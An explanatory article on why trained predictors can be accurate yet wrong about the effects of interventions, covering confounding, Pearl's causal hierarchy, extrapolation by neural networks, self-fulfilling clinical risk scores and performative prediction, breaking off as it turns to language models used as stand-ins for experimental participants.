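# Distribution shift and the limits of what-if reasoning with trained predictors

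## What a predictor learns, and what an intervention changes

Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to train a statistical model and the data on which it is later used. It matters most for predictors, which are models trained to output a likely outcome, or a distribution over outcomes, given inputs like those in their training data. A hospital's score for a patient's risk of sepsis is a predictor, and so is a language model that outputs probabilities for the next word. Predictors are most reliable when nothing has shifted, but people often want to use them to find out what would happen after a deliberate change, such as treating the patient, switching off a gene or warming the ocean. Each of these is an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside instead of observing the value it takes by itself. A predictor can be accurate on all the records collected so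 far and still be wrong about the effect of an intervention.

In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) review automated decision systems in courts, hospitals, schools and social services. They argue that developers build and benchmark most of these systems as prediction problems, but an institution that adopts one is changing its policy. For example, Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System flags pupils at risk of leaving school, and an observational study suggested that it had little or no effect on pupils' outcomes. Even a correct forecast that a pupil will drop out doesn't show whether a tutor or a phone call home would help.

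### Seeing, doing and imagining

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its average error on examples from one joint distribution, P(X,Y), of inputs X and outcome Y. If the model outputs probabilities and the error measure is the usual logarithmic one, the best possible output for an input x is P(Y|X=x), the frequency of each outcome among cases with that input. A flexible model with plenty of data comes close to it. Developers check how close by testing the model on examples held out from training, which come from the same distribution, and neither the training nor the test depends on why X and Y are related.

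The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about a system into three kinds: observational (seeing), interventional (doing) and counterfactual (imagining). *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gave the scheme a full mathematical treatment. The answer to an observational question, such as what a symptom suggests about a disease, is a conditional probability, P(Y|X=x). Ordinary supervised learning answers questions of this kind. The answer to an interventional question, such as whether my headache will go if I take aspirin, is the interventional distribution, P(Y|do(X=x)), where "do" marks that someone has set X. A counterfactual question, such as whether it was the aspirin that stopped my headache, is about what would have happened to this same individual, or in this same run of a process, had something been different.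 As *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) notes, interventional questions are typically about the future, while counterfactual ones are about events that have already occurred.

The formal meaning of "do" comes from a structural causal model, which has one rule for each variable. The rule computes the variable's value from its direct causes and some background randomness. An intervention on X replaces the rule for X with a constant and leaves the other rules unchanged. The distribution of Y under the intervention is how often each value of Y occurs when the background randomness varies as before.

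### Two worlds with the same data

A small example shows why even a perfectly accurate predictor can be wrong about the effect of an intervention. Let X be whether a person takes a certain supplement and Y whether that person is in good health a year later, each coded 1 for yes and 0 for no.

In world A the supplement is inert. A hidden variable Z, which might be wealth, is a fair coin. X matches Z 90% of the time, so the wealthy mostly take the supplement and the others mostly do not. Good health follows with probability 80% if Z=1 and 20% if Z=0. Among people who take the supplement, nine in ten have Z=1, so

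P(Y=1|X=1) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74,

and by the same arithmetic P(Y=1|X=0) = 0.26.

In world B there is no hidden variable. X is a fair coin flip, and taking the supplement raises the probability of good health from 0.26 to 0.74. The records of X and Y look the same in both worlds. Takers in good health make up 37% of them, non-takers in poor health another 37%, and the other two combinations 13% each. Training therefore produces the same predictor, with the same held-out accuracy, in either world.

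If we give everybody the supplement, X no longer depends on Z in world A. Z is still a fair coin, so P(Y=1|do(X=1)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50. In world B, the same probability is 0.74.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Good health among people observed to take the supplement | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Good health among people observed not to take it | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Good health if everyone must take it | 0.50 | 0.74 |
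| Good health if nobody may take it | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Average treatment effect | 0 | 0.48 |

The treatment effect in the last row is the average difference in outcome, across the population, between applying an intervention and not applying it. Z is a confounder, a variable that influences both the presumed cause and the outcome, which makes the two correlate even if neither causes the other. In *Position*, Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025) define confounding as present whenever P(Y|X=x) differs from P(Y|do(X=x)). With a billion more records of X and Y, we could estimate the figure 0.74 more precisely, but we still couldn't tell the worlds apart. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when the available data and assumptions determine it uniquely, and the effect of the supplement is not identifiable from these records alone.

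It becomes identifiable with a different kind of data or with more assumptions. A randomised trial, which assigns the supplement by coin toss, would give 0.50 in world A and 0.74 in world B. If Z was recorded, one could also compare takers with non-takers at each level of Z and average the results, weighted by how common each level is. This gives the right answer only if there are no other confounders, and the records alone are not enough to establish that.

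Confounding can also make an effect appear reversed. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a case in which physicians prescribe a drug mainly to patients with hypertension, who in this imaginary population also tend to have a natural resistance to the disease. Survival is 74% among the treated and 32% among the untreated, yet 25% would survive if everyone were treated and 40% if no one were. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the rest, so the physicians choose well, but treating everyone on the basis of their records would cause many more deaths. In an example from Mlodozeniec and colleagues, people with worse headaches take more aspirin, so headaches last longer on average among those who took larger doses, even though aspirin shortens every headache in their model.

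Such examples are nearly universal, according to the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, proved by Bareinboim and colleagues. For almost any structural causal model (the exceptions have measure zero), observational data are not enough to answer some interventional questions, and observational and interventional data together are not enough to answer some counterfactual questions. The theorem concerns data without assumptions. Much of causal inference consists of showing which modest assumptions, often just a diagram of what can influence what, make a particular question answerable.

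Researchers disagree about how much special machinery this requires. Pearl holds that statistics needs an enriched language that includes the do-operator. Mlodozeniec and colleagues reply that ordinary probability is enough if the analyst writes down one joint model covering both the observed setting and the altered one. For aspirin, they assume that the distribution of headache severity and the body's response to a given dose are the same in both settings, and that only the rule for choosing the dose changes. This gives the same answer as the do-operator. Both sides accept that the assumptions have to come from somewhere other than the records, and the dispute is mostly about words, as Mlodozeniec and colleagues themselves think.

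### Why a perfect trial leaves counterfactuals open

Suppose a trial assigns a treatment X by coin toss, and each patient has a hidden trait U, set by a second fair coin toss. Survival Y could follow either of two rules. Under the first, Y = U, and the treatment does nothing. Under the second, Y = (X xor U), so a patient survives exactly when X and U differ. Under both rules, half the treated patients and half the untreated patients survive, so neither this trial nor a larger one of the same design would find an effect.

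Suppose a patient received the treatment and died, so X=1 and Y=0. If Y=U, then U=0 and the patient would have died without the treatment too, so the counterfactual probability of survival is 0. If Y=(X xor U), then U=1 and the patient would have lived without the treatment, so that probability is 1. Under the second rule, the treatment kills half of all patients and saves the other half, and these effects cancel out in the average.

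Gilligan-Lee, Yīng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Quantum oracles give an advantage for identifying classical counterfactuals* why trial data generally can't determine a counterfactual. If treatment and survival are both yes-or-no variables, there are only four types of patient: those who survive only if treated, those who survive only if untreated, those who always survive, and those who always die. The proportions of these types add up to one, which leaves three unknown numbers, but a trial measures only two, the survival rates with and without treatment. A population split evenly between the first two types would have the same survival rates as one split evenly between the last two, 50% with or without treatment. Pearl writes in his short note *3 layer causal hierarchy* that randomised trials can estimate interventional probabilities, but that computing a counterfactual requires knowing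 the functional rules that produce the outcomes, or at least some of their properties.

Applying the rules still requires deciding what "the same individual" means. Mlodozeniec and colleagues imagine a friend who took aspirin for a headache before an exam, and ask whether a larger dose would have ended the headache in time. The headache should clearly be equally severe in the imagined case, but it is less clear that the tablet should have the same small manufacturing error. Standard definitions hold every source of randomness fixed, which Mlodozeniec and colleagues consider stricter than many practical questions require.

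### Covariate shift, concept shift and support

Machine-learning researchers usually describe the same problem in terms of what has shifted. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while the relation of outcome to input, P(Y|X), stays the same. In a concept shift, P(Y|X) changes. The support of the training data is the region of inputs in which the data has examples. Inputs that are rare in or absent from the training data are called out of distribution, and researchers also apply the term to unfamiliar internal states of a network.

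The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) train a model to predict employment from census data in West Virginia. Its accuracy is 70% there and 61% in Maryland. To find out why accuracy drops, they construct a shared population, weighted towards the kinds of people who are common in both states, and compare accuracy in steps from West Virginia to the shared population to Maryland. Accuracy may fall because Maryland has more people of the kinds that the model already classified poorly in West Virginia, and reweighting the old data can help with that. It may fall because similar people have jobs at different rates in the two states, which calls for new data from Maryland or additional input variables. Or Maryland may have kinds of people who are rare in West Virginia, which calls for a survey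 that includes them. The method needs the shared population because P(Y|X) can only be compared at inputs that occur in both states.

Giving everyone the supplement in world B is a covariate shift, because the number of takers rises but the predictor's 0.74 is still correct for them. In world A, the same act is a concept shift, because the rate of good health among takers drops from 0.74 to 0.50. If the predictor in world A had also received Z as an input, this would be a covariate shift instead, because the intervention doesn't change the rate of good health given both X and Z. But the predictor would have few examples of people with X=1 and Z=0, who make up 5% of the original records and 50% of the population after the intervention. If X had always matched Z, instead of 90% of the time, the records would contain no such people, and the predictor's output for half the population would be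 based on no examples.

A concept shift can also occur when people change their behaviour in response to a policy. A published forecast can have the same effect, which researchers call performative prediction. The economist Robert Lucas gave the classic early statement of this problem, now called the Lucas critique, in 1976. Governments at the time compared policies using large statistical models of the economy, with coefficients fitted to past data. Lucas argued that these coefficients summarised decisions that firms and households made based on the policy in force, so a new policy would change the coefficients too. The standard example is the Phillips curve, the historical pattern in which high inflation went with low unemployment. If a government permanently raised inflation to create jobs, firms would come to expect the inflation and adjust their hiring, and the pattern would disappear.

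Ragnar Frisch and Trygve Haavelmo had made much the same argument decades before. Lucas stressed that models could forecast the economy well from quarter to quarter and still be worthless for comparing policies. Many economists responded by trying to model preferences and technology directly, hoping these would not change when policy did. A more recent answer relies on better measurement. *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?* (McKay and Wolf, 2023) shows that, within a broad family of linearised models, an analyst can work out what a different policy rule would have produced from just the measured effects of surprise departures from the current rule and of news about future departures. This method avoids Lucas's objection as long as the assumptions of that family hold.

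### Where the data runs out

A model still produces an output when an input lies outside its support. The data cannot have determined that output, because infinitely many functions agree on any limited range of inputs and differ beyond it. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) uses the sine curve as an example. Between −π and π, the sine and its ninth-degree Taylor polynomial differ by less than 0.01. At 2π, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 12. With even a little noise, examples from the original range support both continuations equally well.

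What fills the gap is the model's architecture, together with the details of its training. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, fitted the function x² on the range from −3 to 3 with three small networks. The networks differed in their activation function, the simple non-linear curve that each unit applies to its input. All three matched x² almost exactly inside the range, and they left it in different ways outside:

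- With ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged, the network continues in a straight line at roughly its last slope. That line is about 6x − 9, which gives 27 at x=6, where the right answer is 36.
- With the S-shaped sigmoid, whose output is bounded, the network levels off, near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.
- With GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language models, the network follows x² quite well for a while and then grows only linearly. At x=200 it gives about 1,100 instead of 40,000.

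Similar straight lines occur in other networks. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that the output of a two-layer ReLU network quickly becomes linear along any direction leading away from the training data. Training also affects how a network extrapolates. When Rocha and colleagues trained 15 GELU networks of various widths from several random starts, the outputs of 14 grew without limit on both sides. The other network ended with all its input weights positive, and its output flattened out on the left.

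The same effect occurs in engineering. *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering* (2025) describes networks that fit two years of data on how far the ground settles under a load, with a typical error of 2 to 3 millimetres. For year ten, the ReLU network predicts roughly 290 millimetres, which is 190 too high, and the quality of its fit gave no indication of this error.

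Extrapolation sometimes succeeds. A ReLU network trained on the absolute value |x|, over a range that includes the corner at zero, stays accurate arbitrarily far outside that range because it can represent the function's two straight pieces exactly. Rocha and colleagues identify two conditions for success. The architecture must be able to express the true function, and the training range must show enough of that function to identify it. A network trained on three teeth of a fifty-tooth sawtooth function cannot predict the other forty-seven. They also discuss other researchers' finding that, when extrapolating, the predictions of large networks with many inputs often drift towards a constant, roughly the best single guess for the training data, instead of growing without bound. This error is harder to notice, which may make it more dangerous.

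In these examples the unfamiliar inputs lie beyond the edge of a range. Interventions more often create unfamiliar combinations of familiar values, as with the people who have X=1 and Z=0. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) isolates this problem with an image task. Each image shows three handwritten digits. The first digit selects one of the other two, the left if it is below 5 and the right otherwise, and the correct label depends on whether the selected digit is 5 or more. In the training images the ink colour tracks the digit's value, with large digits near red and small ones near green, so a rule based on shape and a rule based on colour label every image identically. After training on up to 60,000 such images, ordinary image networks made no errors on held-out data. But they had learned the colour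 rule, and when the researchers edited one digit at a time, by recolouring or swapping it, the networks gave a different label from the shape rule on 26% of the edits.

Khanzadeh and colleagues prove a lower bound showing that more images of the same kind would not have helped. Suppose that two candidate rules both fit the data perfectly but disagree on a fraction d of the possible interventions. Any model a learner settles on must disagree with at least one of the rules on at least a fraction d/2 of the interventions, and the data cannot determine which rule is true. The bound depends on which combinations appear in the data, not on how often each appears. Breaking the correlation by giving one digit in ten a random colour did help, and the rate of disagreement then fell to 3% as the number of images grew.

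### Asking about the world and asking about the model

The colour-reading networks also show that "what would happen if we changed this?" can be a question about the task or about the network. If we recolour a digit from green to red, the correct label in the intended task stays the same, because it depends on shape, but the network's output may flip. The flipped output would be wrong about the task, but it would be accurate evidence that the network relies on colour.

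Answering a what-if question about the world requires a trial, a natural experiment, or assumptions strong enough to stand in for one. To find out what a model computes, an experimenter can intervene on the model at will. They can edit one input or fix an internal value, rerun the network with the same random numbers, and compare the results. This comparison can even answer counterfactual questions about the model, whereas nobody can observe whether a patient who died would have survived under a different treatment.

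Khanzadeh and colleagues use this to audit 18 networks. They start with a set of candidate descriptions of what each network reads, try an edit for which the candidates predict different outputs, and discard those that the network's output contradicts. They repeat this until no edit within a set limit could separate the remaining candidates, which took 13.6 edits per image on average. Whenever the true description was among the candidates, the remaining ones predicted the network's output to within a small tolerance on every permitted edit.

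Being able to intervene on a network easily does not make the answers reliable. Three of the networks had a second pathway that bypassed an internal unit on which every candidate description relied. Setting that unit by hand did not change the output, but the procedure never ran this test because all the candidates predicted the same result. With the widest range of edits, which included setting the unit directly, 97% of the runs on these networks ended in a void certificate. Twenty randomly chosen extra tests exposed 69% of the void certificates. An edited image or a hand-set internal value may also be out of distribution for the network. The network's output then partly reflects how its architecture extrapolates, which can be a poor guide to how it handles its usual inputs.

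## A clinical risk score that decides who is treated

Doctors often use risk scores to decide whom to treat, and in the mid-1990s researchers came close to testing one on people with pneumonia. They wanted to predict who would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that one of the methods produced readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

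The rule described a real pattern in the records. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the care there worked so well that these patients died less often than others with pneumonia. Without hospital care, their risk is much higher. A hospital that relied on the score for admissions would have sent these patients home, even though their low death rate depended on being admitted.

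The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they reached an AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each feature. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They knew several ways to fix that, such as deleting the asthma feature, but nobody could inspect the networks for other patterns of the same kind. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received especially aggressive care and looked low-risk as a result. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression, where they could change the weight on asthma directly.

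Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, 46 features and a death rate of 11%. Their model computes risk as a sum of separate curves, one for each feature, plus a few terms for pairs of features, so a doctor can inspect each piece. It had an AUC of 0.857 on 4,352 held-out patients, slightly better than random forests (0.846) and logistic regression (0.843). It also assigned lower risk to patients with asthma, and to those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons. The held-out test could not have exposed the problem, because the asthmatic patients in the test set had also received intensive care.

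An expert can delete the asthma curve or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, but only because the expert already knows roughly what the answer should be. Whether the model needs repair depends on its use. In slides for a talk, *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the unedited model good for health insurers, who want to know how many patients will die under the usual care. Insurers need P(Y|X=x), while the hospital needs the risk of death if it sends the patient home, P(Y|do(home), X=x).

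### How a harmful policy can improve a score's accuracy

The asthma rule was strange enough for doctors to notice, but a harmful score can look plausible and pass an accuracy check even after the hospital starts using it. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues show this in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), using a hypothetical medical centre that gives palliative radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. The centre wants to treat fewer patients because radiotherapy has side effects, so it decides to treat only those with the longest expected survival. It trains a model to predict six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to it.

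The policy resembles existing practice. Doctors use the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook, because they expect treatment to be futile.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect. Half the patients have fast-growing tumours, and 50% of them survive six months with radiotherapy and 30% without it. The other half have slow-growing tumours, and 70% of them survive six months with radiotherapy.

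| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survival, fast-growing tumours | 50% | 30% |
| Survival, slow-growing tumours | 70% | 70% |
| Survival, all patients | 60% | 50% |
| AUC of the score | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Because the score takes only two values, its AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had the higher score and the share of non-survivors who had the lower one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues derive this in the 2023 preprint of their paper. Out of 100 patients under the old policy, 35 of the 60 survivors had slow-growing tumours (58%) and 25 of the 40 who died had fast-growing ones (62.5%), so the AUC is 0.60. Under the new policy, both shares are 35 out of 50, so the AUC is 0.70. The score already ranked the fast-growing group lower, so the extra deaths in that group made its ranking more accurate.

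The centre could not have foreseen the problem from its old records, because they contain no untreated patients. In van Amsterdam and colleagues' version, radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumours, so the centre could have withheld it from that group instead, keeping survival at 60% and sparing half the patients the side effects. But the records would look the same if radiotherapy helped only the slow-growing group.

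The general result covers the case where the treatment T, the outcome Y and the single feature X are all binary. A score f(x) estimates the probability that Y=1, and the hospital treats a patient when the score exceeds a threshold λ, so the policy is π_f(x) = 1 if f(x) > λ and 0 otherwise. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a score with its threshold *self-fulfilling* if its AUC stays the same or rises once the policy is in force. They call it *harmful* for a group if that group's outcomes are worse under the new policy than under the earlier one, π₀.

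Their main theorem assumes that the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, that the new policy treats one group and not the other, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Under these assumptions, some scores are both self-fulfilling and harmful, and such scores are not rare. If the treatment never lowers the probability of Y=1 in either group, and neither outcome is certain in either group, every score that fits the assumptions is self-fulfilling. The policy does harm whenever it takes away a treatment that was helping a group or introduces one that harms it. Neither condition involves the score's AUC on past data, so a good validation result, even at other hospitals, does not rule out a harmful self-fulfilling score.

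Only one group's treatment changes under these assumptions, so we can work out what a change in AUC means. The AUC rises when the two groups' outcomes move apart and falls when they move together.

| Outcome predicted, and who gets treatment under the score | Earlier policy | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival; treat those with a good outlook | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
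| Survival; treat those with a good outlook | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Heart attack; treat those at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Heart attack; treat those at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the top row. The bottom row covers a familiar success: doctors start treating people at high risk of a heart attack, the treatment works, and the score's AUC falls because the high-risk group now has outcomes more like everyone else's. A hospital that judged the score by its AUC might then withdraw it. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that scores could be harmful and self-fulfilling with ordinary effect sizes and treatments that help on average. In some cases, the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

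The table doesn't transfer directly to most scores in use, because hospitals rarely treat everyone or no one and most scores use many features. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest using it mainly to work out afterwards whether a score did harm. The broader warning about monitoring doesn't depend on the exact setting, and they note that guidance from American and European medicines regulators focuses on tracking predictive performance.

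### Why a score that stays calibrated has changed nothing

Calibration is the other standard check. A score is calibrated if, of the patients it gives a 30% chance of the outcome, 30% have the outcome, and likewise for every other value. This check would have revealed the problem in the radiotherapy example, because the score gives patients with fast-growing tumours a 50% chance of survival and only 30% now survive.

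It would also have raised an alarm if the policy had helped. Write μ₀(x) for the rate of the outcome in group x under the earlier policy and μ_f(x) for the rate under the new one. Since only the treatment has changed,

μ_f(x) − μ₀(x) = (π_f(x) − π₀(x)) × (effect of treatment in group x).

Calibration before deployment means f(x) = μ₀(x), and calibration afterwards means f(x) = μ_f(x). If both hold, the left side is zero, so one of the factors on the right must be zero, which means that either the group's treatment stayed the same or the treatment has no effect on that group. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a score calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions.

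That conclusion is a little too strong, because the proof shows only that the outcome the score predicts stays the same. If radiotherapy really had been futile for patients with fast-growing tumours, the centre could have withheld it from them and the score would have stayed calibrated, but those patients would have avoided the side effects. The proof also relies on each group having its own score. When several kinds of patients share a score, gains for some can cancel losses for others, so the score can stay calibrated even though the change affected both.

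### Three causal blind spots

Most hospital records mix treated and untreated patients. In *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025) examine three common ways developers deal with this and find that each has a "causal blind spot".

Some developers include the treatment as a predictor. PREDICT, a model built from the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, estimates the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease, and one of its inputs is whether the person takes medication to lower blood pressure. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes, has a systolic blood pressure of 120 and takes the medication, the model estimates a risk of 15%. If we change only the medication input to "no", the estimate falls to 11%. But stopping the medication would be a bad idea. The estimate falls because people who take the medication tend to have conditions that the model doesn't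 include, such as an earlier diagnosis of hypertension, and these conditions raise their risk. This is the same kind of confounding that made a useless supplement look effective in the earlier example.

Other developers restrict the data to patients who did, or did not, receive the treatment. A version of PREDICT trained only on people not taking the medication would again give the woman about 11%, because those people were healthy enough not to need it. This practice is common. A review of models for patients on extracorporeal membrane oxygenation, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs or heart, found 58 studies, all restricted to patients who had been on the machine. Eleven of them explicitly aimed to help doctors decide whether to start it.

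The remaining approach is to ignore treatment, which yields the risk "under current care". The pneumonia models did this, and so does QRISK3, which British general practitioners use to decide who should start statins. Its developers did not account for people who began taking statins during the ten years of follow-up. A score may therefore be low because similar people later received treatment, so a low score doesn't establish that the patient would be safe without it.

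### Performative prediction and the limits of retraining

The usual response to a model that has become inaccurate is to retrain it on newer data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, analyse what happens when the model itself has changed those data. They describe the world's response with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results from using a model with parameters θ. In causal terms, D(θ) is the interventional distribution after someone sets the model's parameters to θ. The model's performative risk is its average error on the data that its own use produces:

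PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ),

where Z is a case, with its inputs and outcome, and ℓ is the error on that case.

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. The two can differ, as Perdomo and colleagues show with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the chance of heads would be 70% if forecasts had no influence, and moves up by a fifth of whatever amount the forecast lies above 50%. Retraining settles at a forecast of 75%, which is accurate, because the forecast raises the chance from 70% to 75%. The forecast with the lowest squared error is 83%. It is an exaggeration, since the chance is then only 77%, but it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. (In the full example, a second kind of coin mirrors this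 one, with tails in place of heads.)

Stability is easier to reach and to check than optimality. As Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, checking stability only requires retraining the model on the data that its own use produces and seeing whether it changes, while confirming that a model is optimal requires knowing how the world would respond to every other model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the error function is smooth and strongly convex (curved like a bowl, with a single lowest point) and if small changes to the model have only small effects on the data. Under similar conditions, every stable model is also close to an optimal one.

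A score can be stable under retraining and well calibrated yet still lead to bad decisions. Suppose the radiotherapy centre treats only patients whose predicted survival is above 60%, and retrains its score once. The score for fast-growing tumours drops from 50% to 30%, so the centre keeps withholding treatment from that group, and further retraining changes nothing. The score is now stable and perfectly calibrated on current patients. Its average squared error has fallen from 0.23 to 0.21, but survival has also fallen, from 60% to 50%.

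This score is even performatively optimal. To get patients with fast-growing tumours treated, a model would have to predict survival above 60% for a group in which 50% survive, so its error would be higher than this score's. Performative risk measures how predictable patients' outcomes are, regardless of how many patients survive.

A treatment threshold also violates the condition that small changes to the model have small effects, because a tiny change in a score can switch the treatment of a whole group. Retraining may then never settle. Suppose a hospital treats anyone whose predicted risk of a heart attack is above 10%, and one group's risk is 20% without treatment and 8% with it. A model trained on untreated patients predicts 20%, so doctors treat the group, and the next model, trained on the treated patients, predicts 8%. Doctors then stop treating the group, its risk returns to 20%,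 and the cycle repeats because no stable model exists. The cause is the same as in the Lucas critique, since each model summarises outcomes under a policy that the model then changes.

The framework also leaves undefined the effect of introducing a model, which a hospital would want to know first, because it only compares models that are all in use. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024) point this out in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* and add a variable for whether the model has been deployed. Introducing the radiotherapy score lowers survival by ten percentage points.

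### What happens to scores in use

Studies have measured shift after deployment, but they rarely identify its cause. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in routine use at a large healthcare organisation, none of which was retrained or adjusted during the study. The performance of all four drifted from what it had been in validation. Calibration consistently worsened, often before any change was detectable in how well the systems ranked patients. This deterioration was associated more with changes in workflow, such as missing or late inputs, than with changes in who the patients were. The study did not examine patient outcomes or isolate the effect of doctors acting on the predictions.

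In practice both kinds of change occur at once. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, model each period's data as a mixture of a part that responds to the model and a part that drifts independently of it. They prove that retraining stays reasonably close to a stable model if the outside drift is slow and the response to the model is not too strong. The limits of stable models still apply.

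A model's accuracy can also decline because treatment succeeds. If a model predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis, and doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone in time, the predicted event doesn't happen and the model appears to have overestimated the risk. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes this as a model becoming a victim of its own success. Acting on a prediction can also make it come true. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) give the example of a clinical team that withdraws life-saving treatment because the predicted risk of death is high.

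Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated how much a model's success could affect its measured performance. They assumed that doctors sometimes acted on a published hospital model's alerts and that their actions sometimes prevented the outcome. As both became more frequent, the model's AUC dropped sharply, although the model itself did not change. In a further simulation, a rise of 16 percentage points in the rate of intervention produced a relative error of about 65% in the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the outcome.

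This makes poor results from real hospitals harder to interpret. An outside evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, cited by Liu and colleagues, found that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that such a result could come from a poor model, or partly from alerts that led to effective treatment; the accuracy figures alone aren't enough to tell which.

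Ansari and colleagues propose a correction. Suppose a model flags 20% of patients, 30% of the flagged patients go on to have the outcome, and the model's use has lowered the overall rate of the outcome by 4 percentage points. If the model affects care only through its alerts, all the prevented cases were among the flagged patients. Without the model, the share of flagged patients with the outcome would have been 0.30 + 0.04/0.20 = 0.50. The correction requires first estimating the 4-point reduction, which is a causal effect.

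### Predicting the risk under each treatment

Van Geloven and colleagues recommend that a model meant for treatment decisions should estimate the risk under each option, P(Y=1|do(T=t), X=x), an approach known as prediction under interventions. For patients with fast-growing tumours, such a model would predict 50% survival with radiotherapy and 30% without. For patients with slow-growing tumours, it would predict 70% either way, if radiotherapy doesn't help them. The doctor could then see who benefits. Sometimes one of the two estimates is enough. For example, if a person's risk without statins is low, there is little reason to prescribe them, however well they work.

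A randomised trial provides these numbers most directly, but trials are often small, exclude many kinds of patients, and lose participants who stop taking the treatment. With ordinary records, the analyst has to adjust for the confounders Z, as with the supplement:

P(Y=1|do(T=t), X=x) = Σ_z P(Y=1|T=t, X=x, Z=z) × P(Z=z|X=x).

An ordinary predictor that includes treatment among its inputs also averages over Z, but it weights each value of Z by how common that value is among people who received treatment t. For PREDICT, that means comparing a medicated group in which many people have a history of hypertension with an unmedicated group in which few do. The formula instead uses the same mix of people for both options. Developers can also use Z to adjust for confounding during training without making it an input to the finished score.

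The estimate still depends on Z including all the important confounders and on each kind of patient having sometimes received each option. The second condition would have been a serious obstacle in the pneumonia study, because asthmatic patients usually went to intensive care, and the records may have included very few treated at home. A better analysis could have revealed that gap, but filling it would have required other data or medical knowledge.

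Follow-up should start at the moment of the decision, and the model shouldn't include consequences of the treatment as predictors. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a study of more than 17 million British adults in which smokers appeared to have a lower risk of dying from COVID-19. The model included respiratory diseases, which smoking causes, so its estimate probably left out part of smoking's harm. The study's researchers had warned against a causal reading, but France nearly excluded smokers from its measures to shield vulnerable people.

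A model for one treatment also doesn't cover every way people respond to a prediction. Kehrenberg and colleagues discuss a bank that charges higher interest to applicants with a high predicted risk of default, which makes default more likely. Predicting the risk at each interest rate might solve this, but it wouldn't help with applicants who change their payment habits to get a better score, because their behaviour alters the model's inputs.

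To find out whether a score helps patients, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, in which randomly chosen caregivers have access to the score and others don't. Comparing outcomes between the two groups' patients measures the effect of the whole policy, including how people respond to the score. Liu and colleagues cite two similar trials outside medicine. In a six-year trial at Georgia State University, advising guided by student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. A large pilot gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool for matching jobseekers to employment programmes. The tool ranked programmes by their estimated treatment effect, which is the right quantity for the decision, but the caseworkers largely ignored it.

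## Language models standing in for people in experiments

Researchers increasingly use language models, which predict how a text continues, to run experiments without human participants. They begin the prompt with a persona, a short description such as "you are a 30-year-old man". They then add one version of a treatment, which might be a price, a news article or a conversation with a chatbot, and ask a survey question. They repeat this for many personas and for each version of the treatment. The difference in average answers between versions is the estimated treatment effect. Some studies replace the short persona with a real person's interview or past survey answers, creating a "digital twin" of that person.

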